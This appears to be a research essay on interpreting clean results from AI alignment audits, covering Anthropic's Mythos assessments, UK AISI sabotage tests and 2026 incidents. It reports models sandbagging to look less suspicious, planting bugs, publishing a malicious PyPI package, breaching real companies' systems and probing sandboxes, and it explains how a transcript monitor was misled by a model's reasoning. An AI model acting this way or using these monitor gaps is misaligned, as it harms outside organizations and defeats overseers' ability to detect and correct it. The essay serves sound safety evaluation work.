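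The alignment audit looked directly for hidden goals and found no sign of any. Anthropic has tried parts of this audit on model organisms. The latest organism planted bugs in code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, though a separate monitoring system detected it. Results from earlier trials, which Anthropic counts as successes, were mixed. In one, an automated audit without human help identified seven of ten odd behaviors that researchers had given to models through written instructions. In another, a quick review found highly concerning deception in all four organisms, but also some concerning behavior in all four baseline models. If any concerning behavior had counted as a positive, all four baseline models would have been false positives.

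These trials suggest how much a clean audit should count. Suppose the audit has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A clean result would then lower a 2% probability of a hidden goal to 0.6%. If half of the models with hidden goals behave like the organism with the memory file, so that the audit flags them no more often than clean models, its sensitivity falls to 37.5% and a clean result lowers the probability only to 1.3%.

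### What carries the conclusion

Anthropic addressed evaluation awareness mainly by relying on evidence from real use inside the company before release. A model can't correctly identify real work as a test, so this evidence avoids the problem that weakens staged temptations. But ordinary work contains few extreme situations.

For those, Anthropic relied on the audit and on realism steering, which suppresses the model's internal signals that it is being tested. Suppressing them made Mythos Preview somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic called this "some evidence" against misbehavior that appears only when a situation seems real, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such misbehavior. It had also given its auditor more realistic tools, but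 hadn't measured the improvement and largely left it out of the assessment.

Real use of a model is informative about hidden goals only if a model with such a goal would act on it there and somebody would notice. Anthropic has partly measured whether somebody would notice. The latest version of one of its monitors flagged at least 94% of attempts at hidden side tasks in a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nobody has measured whether a model with a hidden goal would act on it in real use, because a patient model might wait.

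Anthropic considered that the results might be clean because Mythos Preview had no unknown dangerous tendencies, because it had hidden them, or because the assessment had not brought them out. The company was "moderately confident" that the model had not hidden them, because it seemed bad at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task undetected, it succeeded only about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, although earlier models had almost never succeeded.

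A model that wanted to seem harmless could fail a secret-keeping test on purpose. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because the rise in scores from one generation of models to the next looked plausible. But it had found one transcript, from a different test, in which Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. How much weight a clean audit deserves therefore depends partly on another test whose accuracy is uncertain. Anthropic also used the secret-keeping results to argue that its monitors would catch a harmful attempt, so if the model had underperformed on purpose, both the audit and the argument about monitors would be weaker than they looked.

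### Weights expressed in words

Anthropic listed six ways Mythos Preview might contribute to serious harm and graded the reasons for thinking each unlikely. It graded 11 reasons "moderate", 10 "weak" and none above moderate. One reason, that the model probably has no inclination to do such things, appears under all six. Anthropic graded it moderate in five cases and weak in the sixth, in which the model would run an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers. All six grades rest largely on the same alignment assessment, so a mistake there would affect every one.

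Verbal ratings like "moderate" also don't show how to combine the reasons. Anthropic gave three moderate reasons for thinking that the model won't plant security flaws to help future misaligned models. Three independent reasons would cut the risk to an eighth if each halved it, but to 1/125 if each cut it to a fifth. A reader can't tell how large a reduction Anthropic had in mind, or whether it treated the reasons as independent.

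Anthropic could reasonably reply that a single number would look more precise than its evidence allows. Barrett and colleagues had a similar concern about assigning probabilities to safety cases. A range such as "between a half and a fifth" would avoid this problem and still let outsiders check the arithmetic. They could also see whether a new finding, such as the organism that the audit missed, had changed the company's estimate.

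### Testing for sabotage of safety research

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also had to interpret clean results from tests of unknown sensitivity. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 would secretly do bad work in scenarios where they were research assistants inside an AI company. For example, the assistant might have to write training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, that model was the assistant.

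An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. The researchers read some of the flagged runs and judged every one they read to be a false alarm. Because they never confirmed a case of sabotage, they had no real examples to tune the grader on. Checking flagged runs can remove false alarms, but it can't find sabotage that the grader missed.

If human review removes nearly all false alarms, *f* is close to zero and the likelihood ratio for a clean result is about 1 − *s*. For illustration, a clean result would lower a 2% probability to 0.8% if the test's sensitivity were 60%, but only to 1.8% if it were 10%. Souly and colleagues call their results "initial evidence against" a tendency to sabotage safety research in the Opus 4.5 preview, a phrase that could describe either reduction. They also warn that they might not catch a model with this tendency, since it might act only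 when highly confident of escaping detection.

They did check how realistic their setup was. They rebuilt the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and compared the resulting transcripts with their own staff's real use of it. On ordinary tasks, the best model picked out the simulated transcript 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was unusually sensitive, much as the subject made Kissane and colleagues' shutdown scenario recognizable.

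Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview also refused many of the tasks, often because they objected to the research. A model that openly refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it in secret, so these runs provide little evidence of what the model would have done if it had accepted. The researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, which removed one way of noticing a plan to sabotage the work. Finding no sabotage therefore deserves less weight for GPT-5 than for a model that completed the same tasks with its reasoning visible.

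### Claude's attacks on real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' computer systems. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

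Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into systems unrelated to its exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

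In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution among the permitted targets.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued anything beyond their assigned task or tried to evade oversight, so a negative result on a test for hidden goals could have been correct. But the audits failed to predict how far a model would go to complete an impossible task. In April, Anthropic had described a milder form of this recklessness in Mythos Preview, and thought it "possible (though unlikely)" that extreme cases would amount to one of the six dangers on its list.

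The fourth incident also weakens the argument from experience with earlier models, because an absence of known incidents is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed any that occurred. Although the model involved had no apparent hidden goal and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, the incident was a serious warning sign. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, so in April the company was relying on an absence of warning signs when its logs already contained one that nobody had read.

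### Gaps in coverage and insensitive tests

A set of tests can miss a dangerous tendency because it never creates the situation that brings the tendency out, or because it creates the situation and still fails to detect it. Let *q* be the probability that the tests include a situation that would trigger the tendency, and *d* the probability that they detect it when they do. If we ignore accidental positives, the overall sensitivity is

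$$s=q\,d$$

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *d* is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 5%. The sensitivity is then 0.4, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.63. Raising *d* to 1, which means perfect detection in the situations already covered, would lower the ratio only to 0.53. Keeping *d* at 0.8 and raising *q* to 0.8 would lower it to 0.38. Running the same scenarios more often can raise *d* but not *q*.

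The failure to foresee Mythos 5's behavior looks mainly like a gap in test coverage. Anthropic has since added three scenarios to its standard audits. One is a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, with no permitted solution. Another is a task that the model can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. For each of five of the eight models tested, the table gives the share of runs in which the model showed the behavior the scenario is meant to detect.

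| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An audit that included the first scenario would almost certainly have flagged Mythos 5. But Anthropic built the scenario after studying what Mythos 5 had done, so the 82% is not an independent check of the test. The results for Opus 4.7 are less encouraging, because it had attacked a real company yet did less harm in the simulation than Opus 5, which took part in none of the four incidents. This mismatch may be because Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission, which is a different mistake, or because Opus 5 never encountered the same configuration error.

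Another weakness of the simulation is that in every run with a severely harmful act, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic is unsure how realistic the simulation is and warns against relying on the absolute rates, especially because the auditor tries to provoke bad behavior.

The third scenario is a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This shows that a model can fail the scenario. Without that evidence, the eight clean results would mean much less, because a scenario that no model ever fails would give the same results.

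The incidents also showed that one detector had low sensitivity. Anthropic ran part of its existing offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the records of the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. More scenarios wouldn't have fixed this, because the monitor had the evidence and misclassified it.

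Anthropic also hadn't been looking closely for one of the main problems it found, biased reasoning, which is its term for a model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It later tested for this in 12 scenarios, scoring models from 1 (best) to 10. Most of its older models had median scores between 5 and 7, while Mythos Preview's was 1 and Mythos 5's was 4. Measuring biased reasoning earlier would have revealed a widespread problem, but it wouldn't have singled out Mythos 5, which scored better than most of its predecessors even though it behaved worst.

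### How Anthropic graded its evidence about the incidents

Anthropic also had to decide whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. In July it said that the model appeared to believe this, because the model had repeatedly written so in its reasoning. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

Some of the evidence against the July account came from comparisons. The researchers showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also edited the transcript to make the internet look more real and let the model continue. It expressed more doubt that it was in a simulation but took harmful actions about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that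 the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Anthropic calls further evidence from two interpretability tools "inconclusive" on its own and "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch between what Mythos 5 said and its internal state. The first tool scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. While Mythos 5 was calling the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The second tool describes activations in sentences, which can contain fabricated details. In 44 of the 234 steps in which the model called the environment simulated, these descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

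The weak grade seems right. An evaluator would need to know how often the tool gives the same signal when a model has no doubts to turn 44 out of 234 into a likelihood ratio. Anthropic made a comparison of this sort for the unreleased research model. In 210 answers, the model said that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task, and the tool repeatedly described it as rationalizing in 10 of these. The researchers found no reliable signal of this kind in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but only 15 answers to the same question were left for such a comparison. If those made up the whole control group, a signal with a true rate of 5% would be absent from all of them about half the time.

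Anthropic's reason for ranking its methods is more doubtful. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but experience with a method doesn't show that the method is accurate. Written reasoning had misled the company in July, and Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question. Its answers included an admission of possible harm 13% of the time when it was asked normally and 27% when it was told that the answer was a private note.

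Elsewhere, Anthropic gives a better reason for confidence. It relies most on comparisons of the same automated grader's output under different conditions, because a grader that is generally too strict or too lenient distorts these comparisons less than a single rate. By that standard, the edited transcripts deserve more weight than the model's explanations of itself.

### Outside review

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the reviewers' work as "relatively lightweight". They saw only the internal version of the risk report, so they could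 examine Anthropic's reasoning but not the transcripts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

METR's terms have since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal systems and publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The arrangement makes it harder for Anthropic to publish only its reassuring results.

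People with access to the same evidence can still disagree on a verbal judgment. METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, with access to a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.
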